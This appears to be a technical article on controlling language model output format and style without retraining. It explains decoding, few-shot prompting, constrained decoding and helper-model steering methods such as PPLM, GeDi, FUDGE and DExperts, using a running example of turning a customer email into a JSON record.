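# Controlling the format and style of language model output with prompts, examples and small helper models

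## Controlling a model's output without retraining it

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting, over and over, what comes next. People who build software on such a model often need its output in a fixed format, so that another program can read it, or in a certain style, so that it suits the person who will read it. They could retrain the model, which means changing its weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its predictions. Retraining takes data and computing power, though, and a customer who rents a model through a vendor's interface often has no way to reach the weights. The alternative is to leave the weights alone and work on what surrounds them: the text that goes in, the choice of each word, or the text that comes out. The model that someone controls in this way is the base model. (Textbooks also use that phrase for a model that has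 not yet learned to follow instructions, which is a different sense.)

Suppose an online shop receives this email:

> hi, my blender came today (order 48213) and the jug is cracked!! second time this has happened. don't want another one, just give me my money back. Dana

The shop wants a record for its database in JSON, a plain-text notation that pairs field names with values. Staff will skim these records, so one field should hold a one-sentence summary in formal English. A good result would look like this:

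```
{
  "order_number": 48213,
  "problem": "damaged",
  "request": "refund",
  "summary": "The customer reports that a blender arrived with a cracked jug and requests a refund."
}
```

The shop can set the record's format with a schema, a formal description of the fields and value types an output must contain. In this case, the order number must be an integer, the problem and the request must each come from a short list, and the summary must be text.

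### How a language model writes

A language model writes in tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. The network uses the text so far to compute a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. The probabilities are all positive and add up to one, and together they are called the next-token distribution. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives a toy example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the logits for "all", "the", "your" and "that" are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

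The software around the network then picks one token. It can always take the most likely one (greedy decoding) or draw one at random according to the probabilities (sampling). Most systems sample, and they divide every logit by a chosen number, called the temperature, before applying the softmax. A temperature below one widens the gaps between logits. In the toy case, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95, which is close to greedy decoding. The chosen token joins the text, the network computes a new distribution, and the process repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end.

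Every step takes in all the text before it, and so everything in the prompt bears on every later choice. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models*, write the probability of a whole output X under control conditions C as a product over its tokens:

P(X | C) = p(x₁ | C) × p(x₂ | x₁, C) × … × p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁, C)

If the context C includes a request for JSON, an opening brace becomes more likely as the first token and "Dear" becomes less likely. Once generated, the brace becomes part of the context and makes a quotation mark more likely as the next token. These changes to the context alter the activations, which are the intermediate values the network computes, but leave the weights unchanged.

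The softmax never returns exactly zero, so a prompt can make a bad token very unlikely but cannot rule it out. These small risks add up over the length of a record. If each of 60 tokens had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking the JSON, about 6% of the shop's records would be broken.

### Format and style

A program can check a format by trying to parse Dana's record, confirming that all four fields are there and testing whether the order number is an integer. It has no such test for whether the text is formal, so the shop needs a person, another language model or a classifier (a small model trained on labelled texts to score new ones) to judge that. Liang and colleagues call the two cases hard control (structure, length, vocabulary) and soft control (style, sentiment, topic). *IFDECORATOR* (2025), a paper on training models to follow instructions, separates requirements by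 whether they allow "clear yes/no validation", which is possible for a length of exactly 100 words but not for emotional tone. Some requirements are near the border. Counting full stops is a fair test of whether a summary is one sentence, but the extra full stop in a name like "Mr. Ruiz" makes the count wrong.

The difference matters in practice because each kind of checker does poorly at the other's job. *VerIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) compared them on a test in which the checker sees an instruction and two responses and must pick the one that follows the instruction better. When the worse response broke a hard constraint, automatically written code picked correctly 60.6% of the time, and QwQ-32B, a language model that reasons before it answers, did so 31.5% of the time. When the problem was style or content, the code was right 13.2% of the time and the language model 48.1%. The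 language model did worst on length and keywords, perhaps because such models count badly. These results support using code to check hard constraints and a language model to check style and content. They also give little reason to trust the language model's choices, since guessing between two responses would be right half the time.

A newer judge does better but is still unreliable. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) used the model Gemma-4-31b to judge whether document sections met requirements that no program could test, and compared its verdicts with those of human annotators. The model reached an F1 score of 0.73, where 1 means the judge finds every case the humans found and no false ones. Any figure for how often a model meets a style requirement includes this kind of error, so a difference of a few points between two methods may come from the judge.

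Requirements also differ in how much failure they tolerate. A parser rejects a record with even one missing bracket, so "valid JSON" has to hold every time. Formality is a matter of degree: "says the jug is cracked" is a little less formal than "reports that the jug is cracked", and either is acceptable to the shop. Format requirements tend to be stricter than style requirements, but "about 20 words" allows some variation and "never insult the customer" allows none. For requirements that hold by degree, a useful measure is calibration, meaning how closely the measured property of the output matches the requested value.

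### Four means of control

An instruction is a requirement that the user states in words in the prompt. The shop could write, "Return a JSON object with these four fields. Write the summary as one formal sentence." Instructions can also clarify an ambiguous field name, for instance by specifying that "request" means what the customer wants now, not what the shop offered last time. Vendors use instructions too. Jurafsky and Martin report that the system prompt for Claude Opus 4, the text that Anthropic places before the user's input, is 1,700 words long and includes a rule on how long a bullet point should be.

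Few-shot examples are sample inputs and outputs, or sample texts, that the user places in the prompt for the model to imitate. Two old emails with their finished records would show that the shop files a cracked jug under "damaged" and how formal its summaries usually are, which is hard to put into words. Jurafsky and Martin suggest that examples help mainly by showing the task and the form of the output. Even examples with wrong answers can improve results.

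A helper model is a smaller model that scores, adjusts or rewrites the base model's output, or writes its prompt. While the base model writes Dana's summary, a formality classifier could raise the probability of "requests" and lower that of "wants". A number called the steering strength sets how far the classifier can move the base model's probabilities. Another kind of helper would rewrite the summary after it is finished. *Manipulating Transformer-Based Models* (2025) notes that helpers that act during generation add computation and sometimes make the text less fluent.

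At each step, constrained decoding uses a formal grammar or schema to determine which tokens may come next and gives all others probability zero. After the field name "request", for example, the model can write only "refund", "replacement" or another value on the shop's list. This is the only method that removes the risk left by the softmax, which gives every token some probability, even an invalid one. It does not make the summary more formal, or make "refund" more likely than "replacement" when a customer wants her money back.

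Vendors now sell constrained decoding as a service, but the guarantee that output will match the schema has exceptions. Anthropic's developer guide, *Structured outputs*, lists three: the model may refuse the request for safety reasons, the reply may reach its length limit before the record is complete, and a value from a fixed list may come back with different capitalization. OpenAI's equivalent guide, also called *Structured outputs*, warns that the model may invent values when the input does not fit the schema. An email with no order number would cause a similar problem if the schema requires an integer, because the model could not enter "not stated". The shop can let the field hold an empty value, which the schema language allows, and add an instruction on when to use it.

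### What access each means needs

Instructions and few-shot examples require only sending text to the model and receiving text back. The same is true of a helper model that writes the prompt or rewrites a finished summary. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and Finlayson, 2024) separates methods that work on partial or whole texts from methods that act on single tokens, which typically assume access to the logits or probabilities. Helpers that adjust word choices are single-token methods. Two early examples, FUDGE and GeDi, use small classifiers to shift the base model's next-token distribution.

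A few methods change the base model's internal activations. Plug and Play Language Models (PPLM) uses a classifier to compute the changes as the model writes, and *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) describes other methods that add a fixed direction, called a steering vector. Both approaches need access to the model's internals, which in practice means a model whose weights the user can download and run.

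Providers of closed models often withhold even the token probabilities. OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* warns that the available settings vary by model, particularly among newer reasoning models. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on the company's developer forum, a user reports that several GPT-5 models return the error "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" (logprobs are the logarithms of the token probabilities), though the same user still got some from GPT-5.1. Even when the probabilities are available to read, a steering helper also has to change them at every step.

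Constrained decoding also has to change the model's next-token probabilities, but the vendor can do that on its own machines. The shop sends its schema along with the email and receives text. The shop can therefore get a guaranteed format from a closed model, but a formality classifier of its own would usually have only the finished text to work with.

### Measures

The compliance rate is the share of outputs that meet the stated requirement. Task accuracy is the share of outputs whose content is right, whatever their form. Three possible replies to Dana's email show how the two come apart:

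| Output | Compliance | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The record above | success | success |
| The same record, but with "replacement" as the request | success | failure |
| The right record, after the words "Here is your record:" | failure | success |

The second reply is the worst for the shop because it passes every automatic check, and Dana gets another blender. A program that expects JSON will reject the third reply at once, so somebody can fix it.

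Models often produce JSON that satisfies a schema but contains wrong values. Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, gave 21 models a source text, a question and a schema, and compared every value in the resulting JSON with a reference answer. On 5,000 records from written passages, GPT-5.4 satisfied the schema 99.97% of the time, but got only 82.5% of individual values and 48.6% of whole records right. The figure for whole records is lower because a single wrong value makes a record wrong. If a record has four fields, each right 82.5% of the time, and the errors are independent, all four will be right in about 46% of records. The best model on individual values, GLM-4.7, got 83.0% right. On meeting transcripts, no model got more than 23.7% of values right, though most still produced valid JSON for at least four records in five.

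The scoring is harsh, which makes the gap look somewhat wider than it is. "United States" counts as wrong where the reference has "American", and so does a correct list in a different order. Singh and colleagues switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could, and the models they tested are older than the current generation. Their company, JigsawStack, sells one of the models in the comparison, although that model does not come first. A record that fails the schema also scores zero on its values, so their measure of accuracy partly depends on format. This makes almost no difference for GPT-5.4 on written passages, where almost no record fails.

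Singh and colleagues also tested schema enforcement by the vendor on 115 meeting transcripts. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, compliance rose from 86.0% to 95.6% and the share of correct values from 23.7% to 27.0%. With GPT-5.4, compliance fell from 86.9% to 80.8% and the share of correct values from 18.0% to 17.3%. The sample is small and covers three models, but the results give no sign that schema enforcement fixes wrong values.

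Text is fluent if it reads as smooth, coherent language. Liang and colleagues give the example "Tomatoes need sun water good grow", which is on topic but not fluent. Fluency matters most for helper models that adjust word choices, because a strong push towards formal words can make a sentence incoherent. Researchers ask people to rate fluency, or they measure the probability that another language model assigns to the text.

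The methods differ in how many input and output tokens they use, how many extra calls they need, and how much delay they add. Few-shot examples lengthen every prompt. If the shop's two sample emails and records take 500 tokens and it handles 10,000 emails a day, it pays for five million extra tokens daily, though vendors may discount text that repeats from call to call. A helper that steers word choices has to run at every token. Constrained decoding adds little overhead by comparison. Anthropic adds a short description of the format to the prompt, which the customer pays for, and the first request with a new schema takes longer while the system prepares the grammar. The system then keeps the grammar for 24 hours after its last use.

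## From 2019: small models that adjust a large model's word choices

In 2019 the shop could not have got its formal summary by asking for one. GPT-2, the large model that OpenAI released that year, was trained only to continue text. Given Dana's email and the words "Summarize this formally", it might have continued with a second complaint. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) wrote in *CTRL* that prompts offered only "a rough guide or starting point" for the output. Control had to come either from the model's training or from a second model that adjusted the first one's word choices as it generated text.

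Keskar and colleagues trained a model with 1.63 billion weights on 140 gigabytes of text, putting a control code, a label such as Wikipedia, Horror or Reviews, in front of each passage. The model learned to predict each passage given its code, so a user can pick a code to control what kind of text it writes. After the opening words "A knife", the Horror code produces a story with a scream and a spider, while the Reviews code produces a satisfied customer's review with a rating of 4.0. Training took about two weeks on 256 cores of Google's AI chips. The codes come from the training data, so a business that wanted one for "formal one-sentence summary" would have to label examples and train the model again.

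### The rule behind the helpers

Suppose a restaurant review so far reads "The soup was", and the finished review should have some attribute, such as being positive. The base model supplies the probability of each next token. What the user wants is the probability of each next token given that the review will turn out positive. Bayes' rule, which relates a conditional probability to its reverse, connects the two:

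P(next token | text so far, attribute) = P(next token | text so far) × P(attribute | text so far and next token) / P(attribute | text so far)

The divisor is the same for every candidate token, so it only rescales the results. Leaving it out gives the rule on which most of these helpers rest, where ∝ means "is proportional to":

P(next token | text so far, attribute) ∝ P(next token | text so far) × P(attribute | text so far and next token)

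The helper estimates the last factor, which is the chance that the review will end up positive if this token comes next. Nobody can compute this chance exactly for a large language model, because that would mean judging whether the review is positive under every possible ending and weighting the verdicts by the base model's probabilities. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so there are roughly 10⁹⁴ endings of just 20 tokens. Much simpler models, such as hidden Markov models, allow an exact sum, and some later helpers use them for that reason.

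With three candidate words, the arithmetic looks like this:

| Word | Base probability | Helper's chance of a positive text | Product | Result | Result with the helper's factor squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| delicious | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 35% | 47% |
| fine | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 59% | 52% |
| cold | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 6% | 1% |

The products add up to 0.51, and dividing each product by 0.51 gives the new probabilities. If the helper's estimates are right, 0.51 is also the chance of a positive review before any steering. A word gains probability when its factor is above 0.51, so even the lukewarm "fine" rises from 50% to 59%.

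The last column shows the effect of steering strength, which here is the exponent on the helper's factor. An exponent of zero leaves the base model's probabilities unchanged, one follows Bayes' rule, and two squares the factor. At three, "delicious" becomes more likely than "fine". The software applies the steering by multiplying the logarithm of the helper's factor by the steering strength and adding the result to the base model's logit. As the strength grows, the base model has less influence, and eventually the most positive word becomes the most likely whether or not it fits the sentence.

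### Four ways to estimate the missing factor

Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, avoided scoring candidate words one by one. Their method, PPLM, steered a GPT-2 model of 345 million weights with a classifier of only about a thousand. They trained it on SST-5, a set of movie reviews that people had rated for sentiment. The classifier takes the base model's own activations as input. Before each new token, PPLM goes through these steps:

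1. The base model runs as usual, and the classifier estimates the chance that the text is positive.
2. The software computes a gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the stored activations would raise that chance fastest.
3. It moves the activations a little in that direction, and repeats the process three to ten times.
4. The base model computes a new next-token distribution from the altered activations.

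Optimizing only for the classifier's score quickly produces nonsense that scores well. PPLM therefore penalizes large departures from the model's original distribution, and mixes the altered and original distributions before choosing a token.

People judged texts that continued openings such as "The potato" and "The country". Plain GPT-2 matched the requested sentiment 19.3% of the time. The gradient steps raised that to 39.6% but lowered fluency from 3.54 to 2.79 on a five-point scale. Dathathri and colleagues did as well with a much simpler method. They drew several samples from the unsteered model and kept the one that the classifier scored highest, which gave 41.5% with fluency of 3.65. Combining the two methods gave 73.7% with fluency of 3.29. Picking the best of several samples only works if the base model sometimes writes what the user wants. When the target was a topic such as space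 or religion, picking raised the share of texts on topic only from 11.1% to 15.8%, while the gradient steps alone reached 46.9%.

PPLM was also very slow. A conventional classifier would also be slow, because it would have to run once for every token in the vocabulary, reading the text with that token attached. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, got the same information from two runs of a small helper model. The helper was similar to CTRL but smaller, a 345-million-weight GPT-2 trained further on movie reviews, each with a code for positive or negative. At every step it runs once under each code, and each run gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Suppose the text so far fits both codes equally well, and "delicious" has a probability of 0.03 under the positive code and 0.01 under the negative one. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the text with "delicious" added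 is positive is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.01), or 75%.

This comparison also removes much of the helper's bias towards its training material. A movie-review model gives "cinematic" a high probability under both codes, so the two cancel out and GeDi does not favour the word. Krause and colleagues tested this on the openings of 50 book chapters. Readers said that 61% of the continuations resembled movie reviews when the helper wrote them itself under the positive code, but only 2% did when it steered GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. On a five-point scale of positivity, GPT-2 XL alone scored 3.18. GeDi raised this to 3.65 or lowered it to 1.98, compared with 3.53 and 2.62 for PPLM. Generation with GeDi took 0.095 seconds per token, compared with 0.060 for GPT-2 XL alone and 3.1 for PPLM.

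A stronger push towards negative text can also change the style in unwanted ways. A version of the helper with a simpler training objective lowered positivity to 1.85, but its texts read less like books (3.62 out of 5, against 4.18 for GPT-2 XL) and 16% resembled movie reviews.

GeDi's helper estimates how positive the text is so far, but the rule requires the probability that the finished text will be positive. The two are often close for sentiment but differ greatly for a rhyme, which is absent until the last word. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) therefore trains its classifier on unfinished text. A formal sentence of ten tokens becomes ten training examples (the first token, the first two, and so on), all labeled "formal". The classifier learns which beginnings tend to lead to formal sentences. It is small and scores only the base model's 200 most likely tokens at each step, which keeps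 the extra computation low.

Yang and Klein tested FUDGE on a strict format, the closing couplets of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets. Given the first line of each couplet, GPT-2 had to write a second line that had ten syllables in iambic meter, rhymed with the first and ended a sentence. They trained three classifiers, one for each requirement, on 10 million passages generated by GPT-2, and FUDGE added up the logarithms of the classifiers' estimates. FUDGE met all three requirements 44% of the time, compared with 21% for a version of GPT-2 retrained for the task and 0% for both PPLM and GPT-2 alone. To rhyme with "fear", FUDGE wrote "That's pretty clear", where "pretty" adds the two syllables needed to make "clear" the tenth.

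In achieving this, the method made the text somewhat less fluent. Perplexity, a measure of how badly another language model predicts the text, rose from 44 to 71. (A perplexity of 44 means that, on average, the other model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 44 equally likely tokens.) A 44% success rate is impressive for verse, but at that rate a program that requires valid JSON would reject more than half of the outputs.

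In another experiment, closer to the shop's summary, Yang and Klein used FUDGE to make English translations of casual Spanish conversations more formal, with a classifier trained on sentences about entertainment and music. On a scale from 0 to 1, average formality rose only from 0.41 to 0.48, while BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations, stayed at about 22. They also tried a second model that rewrote the finished translations. Formality reached 0.97, but BLEU fell below 10 because the rewriting lost much of the meaning. Many of FUDGE's changes were small, such as capitalizing the first letter of a sentence. Yang and Klein did not increase the steering strength to make the text more formal, since any exponent other than one departs from Bayes' rule.

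Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, dropped the classifier altogether. They trained one small language model, the expert, on text with the desired attribute, and another, the anti-expert, on text with the opposite one. At each step the software combines the logits of all three models:

new logit = base logit + α × (expert logit − anti-expert logit)

Here α is the steering strength. In terms of probabilities, the formula multiplies the base model's probability for each token by the ratio of the expert's probability to the anti-expert's, raised to the power α, and then rescales. If "delicious" is three times as likely under the expert as under the anti-expert, an α of 1 triples its weight, and the α of 3.2 that Liu and colleagues used for sentiment multiplies it by about 34. Changes this large could easily produce gibberish, so DExperts first discards the base model's least likely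 tokens. The helpers can then only adjust the probabilities of tokens that were already plausible under the base model.

The helper models can be trained with little data and computing time. About 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative movie reviews were enough for sentiment, and even the largest helpers took less than four minutes each to train on a single graphics processor. For toxicity (insults, threats and the like), Liu and colleagues had about 160,000 toxic comments, but training on as few as 650 still reduced the toxicity of GPT-2's output to about GeDi's level.

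### What the steering cost

Liu and colleagues also compared several of these methods, using GPT-2 Large as the base model for PPLM, GeDi and DExperts. The goal was to write positive text from neutral prompts, which GPT-2 continued with positive and negative text about equally often. The times come from their toxicity experiments, for passages of up to 20 tokens.

| Method | Positive outputs | Perplexity | Seconds per passage |
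|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large alone | 50.0% | 29 | 0.09 |
| PPLM | 52.7% | 142 | 25.39 |
| CTRL | 61.8% | 44 | not reported |
| GeDi | 86.0% | 58 | 0.28 |
| DExperts | 94.5% | 46 | 0.33 |

PPLM's average perplexity is so high because a few of its outputs were gibberish. The classifier that counted positive outputs was trained on the same collection of movie reviews as the DExperts helpers, which may have favored DExperts. But human raters also preferred DExperts. When the task was to continue a positive opening with negative text, they chose it over GPT-2, CTRL and PPLM in 62% to 78% of comparisons.

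Every method that changed the sentiment also raised perplexity. Some of that increase is harmless, because an upbeat ending to a neutral sentence is less predictable than a neutral one. Liu and colleagues tried values of α up to 3.4 and chose 3.2 because above that, each gain in positivity came with a larger loss of fluency. Positive text was much harder to produce after openings that GPT-2 always continued negatively, where DExperts succeeded only 36% of the time.

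Their attempt at rewriting shows a different kind of damage. They replaced GPT-2 with a model that reproduces its input, and steered it towards positive wording. The input "Great food but horrible staff" came out as "A very nice restaurant", which is fluent and positive but omits the complaint. If a shop steered Dana's summary towards politeness this way, the summary could leave out the cracked jug.

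These results come from a time when models without steering ignored instructions, so they are weak evidence about whether a helper would improve on a current model that is simply asked for formal prose. There is also some evidence that the helpers' advantage does not carry over reliably to newer models. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested GeDi and DExperts on a version of Llama 3.1 8B without instruction training and used GPT-4o to judge the output. When the target was polite, neutral or impolite text, prompting produced the right class 57% of the time, DExperts 69% and GeDi only 22%. With three reading levels as targets, all three methods scored between 35% and 39%, barely better than guessing. The two helpers were baselines for the paper's own method, which steers using word statistics, so they may not have been tuned as carefully as possible.

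### Copying the effect of training

After vendors began to sell models trained to follow instructions, researchers found another use for small helper models. In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) reused the DExperts formula to transfer the effects of training from a small model to a large one, a method they call proxy-tuning. The expert is a small model after some further training, and the anti-expert is the same model before it. The difference between their logits captures what the training changed, and the software adds that difference to the logits of a large model that never had the training.

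With Llama 2 models of 7 billion weights as helpers, proxy-tuning made the 70-billion-weight base model behave much like the chat version that Meta had trained directly, closing 88% of the gap between them on average over five tests. It closed only about half of the gap on arithmetic word problems, where accuracy rose from 9.6% to 32.0%, compared with 51.8% for the directly trained model. In a test with misleading questions, the words that proxy-tuning boosted most came from phrases like "There is no scientific" and "It's important to". Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that instruction training mainly changes reasoning and style, and adds little knowledge.

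One of their experiments tested format directly, using arithmetic problems. The training solutions put intermediate equations in double angle brackets and the final answer after four hash signs, which an untrained model is very unlikely to do. Liu and colleagues trained the small helper on 7,500 of these solutions and used it to steer the 70-billion-weight model. More than 99.7% of the outputs gave the final answer after the hash signs, a format that came from the helper. The large model improved the arithmetic, with accuracy reaching 53.9%, compared with 40.6% for the helper alone. Liu and colleagues did not test whether a few sample solutions in the prompt would have taught the same format, which would have been much less work.

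A larger base model does not always help. On one test of writing Python code, a helper trained on code solved 68.9% of problems by itself and 65.7% when it steered a 13-billion-weight model. On the misleading questions, answers became more truthful as the steering strength α rose to 2, but they were most informative at 0.4, probably because stronger steering made the model decline to answer more often.

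Adding logits token by token requires all the models to have the same vocabulary. This ruled out most pairings of models from different companies until researchers found a way to convert each model's predictions into probabilities for single bytes, the units in which computers store text. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) applies this method to Llama 3.1 8B, using two one-billion-weight OLMo 2 models as helpers. The combination consistently beat both the Llama model alone and the small trained helper alone.

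### A second prompt in place of a helper

DExperts and proxy-tuning both compare two sets of predictions. A single model can produce both sets. *PREADD* (Pei, Yang and Klein, 2023) runs the base model twice at each step, once with the ordinary prompt and once with an extra sentence in front, such as "The following text exhibits a very positive sentiment and/or opinion." It then multiplies the difference between the two sets of log-probabilities by α and adds the result to the ordinary set.

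Suppose the extra sentence doubles the probability of "delicious" from 0.2 to 0.4. An α of 1 gives 0.4, the same as including the sentence in the prompt. An α of 2 doubles it again, to 0.8 before rescaling. An α of −1 halves the original 0.2 to 0.1, so a sentence that asks for something can also steer the model away from it. The method needs no training data or helper model, but it runs the large model twice for every token.

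Negative steering was useful because the models of the time handled prohibitions badly. Pei and colleagues gave 1,000 toxic openings to OPT-6.7B, a model without instruction training. Its continuations had an average toxicity of 0.375 on a scale from 0 to 1. Telling it not to be toxic raised this to 0.441. PREADD, using a sentence that encouraged toxicity and an α of −1, lowered the score to 0.299, while FUDGE lowered it to 0.355. In the sentiment test, the model had to continue a positive movie review negatively. A plain prompt succeeded 31% of the time, FUDGE 53%, and PREADD with an α of 2 succeeded 63% of the time. Perplexity rose from 51 to 68, and beyond an α of about 2.5 the text tended to become incoherent.

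### Several attributes at once

A user may want text that is joyful, humorous and professional, but adjusting one of these attributes can alter the others. *C3TG*, a paper by Li, Yang and colleagues from the 2026 AAAI conference, handles up to 17 attributes in two phases. The first uses copies of Llama 2, each trained on text with one attribute. The software raises each copy's next-token probabilities to a power, which is larger for attributes that matter more to the user, and multiplies the results. With two equally weighted models, each exponent is 0.5, so a word with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1 gets 0.2 before rescaling. A word that has a near-zero probability in either model stays rare.

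The second phase revises the finished text. Small classifiers score it for every attribute, and the system compares the scores with the targets, for example 0.9 for joy and 0.85 for humor. Another copy of Llama 2 turns the largest shortfalls into a rewriting instruction, such as a request to bring out courage while keeping the meaning. The system penalizes rewrites that shift attributes meant to stay the same. The cycle runs up to three times, and if no version reaches the targets, the system keeps the one with the best overall score.

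On short everyday stories, C3TG reached 90.4% accuracy on the requested attributes, and an ordinary prompt reached 89.5%. Human raters gave them 4.74 and 4.73 out of 5 for matching the request, though they found C3TG's text more fluent. C3TG's first phase, which steers the model word by word, reached only 65.2% on its own, and rewriting then raised this to 90.4%. C3TG had a clearer advantage when the attributes conflicted. With targets of 0.7 for fear and 1.0 for joy, its scores missed by 0.08 on average, against 0.19 for the prompt. All these accuracy figures come from classifiers, which favors a system that keeps rewriting until its own classifiers give high enough scores.

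### What remains when the probabilities are hidden

A vendor that returns only text rules out PPLM, GeDi, FUDGE, DExperts, proxy-tuning, PREADD and the first phase of C3TG.

Small helper models can sometimes steer a large model with only partial access to its predictions. In 2021 OpenAI's interface gave the 100 most likely tokens at each step for GPT-3, which was enough for DExperts to steer the smallest GPT-3 model. The chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 52% to 11%, about as low as with GPT-2. By the time of the proxy-tuning experiments, the interface for GPT-3.5 gave only the top five tokens and could not continue a partly written reply, so Liu and colleagues could test only multiple-choice questions with one-letter answers. Helpers trained on recent news raised accuracy on current events from 54.2% to 56.5%, but the same setup could not have steered a full sentence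 of Dana's summary.

Two of the techniques need only the text that the model returns. The shop can request several summaries and use a classifier to pick the most formal, as in the simpler half of the PPLM experiment. It can also score a finished summary and send it back with a request for specific changes, as in C3TG's second phase. Both require extra calls to the base model, and neither can produce wording that the model would not write when asked.

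## From 2020: examples in the prompt

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, had 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Like GPT-2, it was trained only to continue text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) showed that a user could give it a task by putting some solved examples in the prompt, followed by an unfinished one. The most likely continuation of a repeated pattern is more of the same, so the model completes the last example in the same form as the others, without a helper model.

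Brown and colleagues compared three kinds of prompt. A zero-shot prompt only describes the task, a one-shot prompt adds one example, and a few-shot prompt adds as many examples as fit in the model's context window. GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens held 10 to 100 examples.

One of their tests, LAMBADA, shows how examples can set a format. The model has to supply the last word of a passage. Without a sign that the sentence should end after one word, a language model also assigns probability to words that would continue it. Earlier researchers had filtered out such words. Brown and colleagues instead showed GPT-3 passages that ended in a blank, each followed by an arrow and the missing word. Accuracy reached 86.4%, compared with 76.2% without examples and 68.0% for the best earlier system. The blank may account for part of the gain, since the prompts without examples did not have one. With a single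 example, accuracy was 72.5%, lower than with none, perhaps because the model needed several to recognize the pattern.

### Three emails and their records

For the shop, a prompt with three examples could look like this:

```
Email: Hello, the kettle I ordered (no. 47102) has a dent in the lid. Could you send me another? Thanks, Priya
Record: {"order_number": 47102, "problem": "damaged", "request": "replacement", "summary": "The customer reports that a kettle arrived with a dented lid and requests a replacement."}

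Email: STILL no toaster!!! 3 weeks now. i want my money back. Tom
Record: {"order_number": null, "problem": "not delivered", "request": "refund", "summary": "The customer reports that a toaster has not arrived after three weeks and requests a refund."}

Email: Order 47655. I asked for a red mixer and got a blue one. I was going to swap it, but I'll keep it if you take something off the price. Marek
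Record: {"order_number": 47655, "problem": "wrong item", "request": "discount", "summary": "The customer reports that a mixer arrived in the wrong color and requests a discount."}

Email: hi, my blender came today (order 48213) and the jug is cracked!! second time this has happened. don't want another one, just give me my money back. Dana
Record:
```

The examples in this prompt show, without written instructions, that the record takes up one line with nothing around it, that a missing order number becomes "null", and that a dent counts as "damaged". Marek's email shows what to enter when a customer has second thoughts. The summaries show what tone to use, since they all open the same way, leave out the customer's name and turn Tom's shouting into a plain statement.

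The examples also don't cover every case. Dana writes that this is the second time, but none of the other three customers had a repeat problem, so the examples don't show whether the summary should mention it. One written instruction would make that clear. Researchers have since used examples to recover accuracy that a model loses when it has to follow a format, and to show a model an author's prose or a project's code style.

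A model may also ignore an example. In *Open-Domain Implicit Format Control for Large Language Model Generation*, Yao, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave chat models a question along with a sample question and answer, and the models were supposed to copy the form of the sample answer. One sample answer calculated how long a train takes to clear a tunnel as "400 / 10 = 40 seconds", leaving out the step that adds the two lengths. A written rule about which step to skip would be longer and clumsier. But the models, which had 7 billion and 52 billion weights, often used their usual format instead. Another language model rated how well their answers matched the samples on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average scores were between 0.62 and 0.81. Retraining on such samples raised the scores to between 0.86 and 0.93.

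### What a model takes from an example

Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, argued that the examples in a GPT-3 prompt more often help the model locate a task it has already learned than teach it a new one. Ten pairs of sentences are too few to teach French, for instance, so the vocabulary and grammar must come from training, and the examples only show that the user wants a translation.

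They tested this on French-to-English translation with a GPT-3 model called Curie. A bare prompt without examples, which gave the French sentence after "French:" and then "English:", got a BLEU score of 33.3. Adding ten examples to this prompt raised the score only to 33.4, and ten examples in Brown and colleagues' layout got 27.9. Adding a single example to the bare prompt lowered the score to 27.6, because the model treated the example as the start of a story and carried its content into the next translation.

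This is weak evidence for a general claim. It covers one task, and on a smaller model the bare prompt did slightly worse than the ten examples in the original layout. Brown and colleagues had also reported a score of 38.3 with 64 examples, probably on the same model as Curie. Reynolds and McDonell thought examples were the better choice when a task needs "a bespoke format", as the shop's does.

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested which parts of the examples in a prompt mattered. They used six language models, ranging from one with 774 million weights to GPT-3, on 26 sets of classification and multiple-choice questions, usually with 16 examples in the prompt. They replaced the correct labels with random ones, so a positive review might be labelled "negative". Accuracy fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points, and the models still did much better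 than with no examples.

Other changes lowered performance more. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated text lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most cases. Using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. When the prompt listed inputs without labels, or labels without inputs, the gain from examples disappeared. The models were relying on the examples to show the kind of text to expect, the set of possible answers and the pairing of inputs with answers. All three are matters of form, which suggests that examples convey a format well even when they convey little else.

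There were exceptions to these averages. On one set of economic texts, random labels lowered one model's score by nearly 14 points. All the tasks had a fixed list of answers, so the results do not show what effect a wrong summary in an example would have. Min and colleagues also suspected that examples would fail for tasks where the link between input and answer is new to the model. The shop can expect a model to know that a cracked jug is damaged. But if the shop filed cracked jugs under a private code such as "K7", the model could learn the code only from the examples, and an error in them would probably matter more.

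### Order, copying and the cost of more examples

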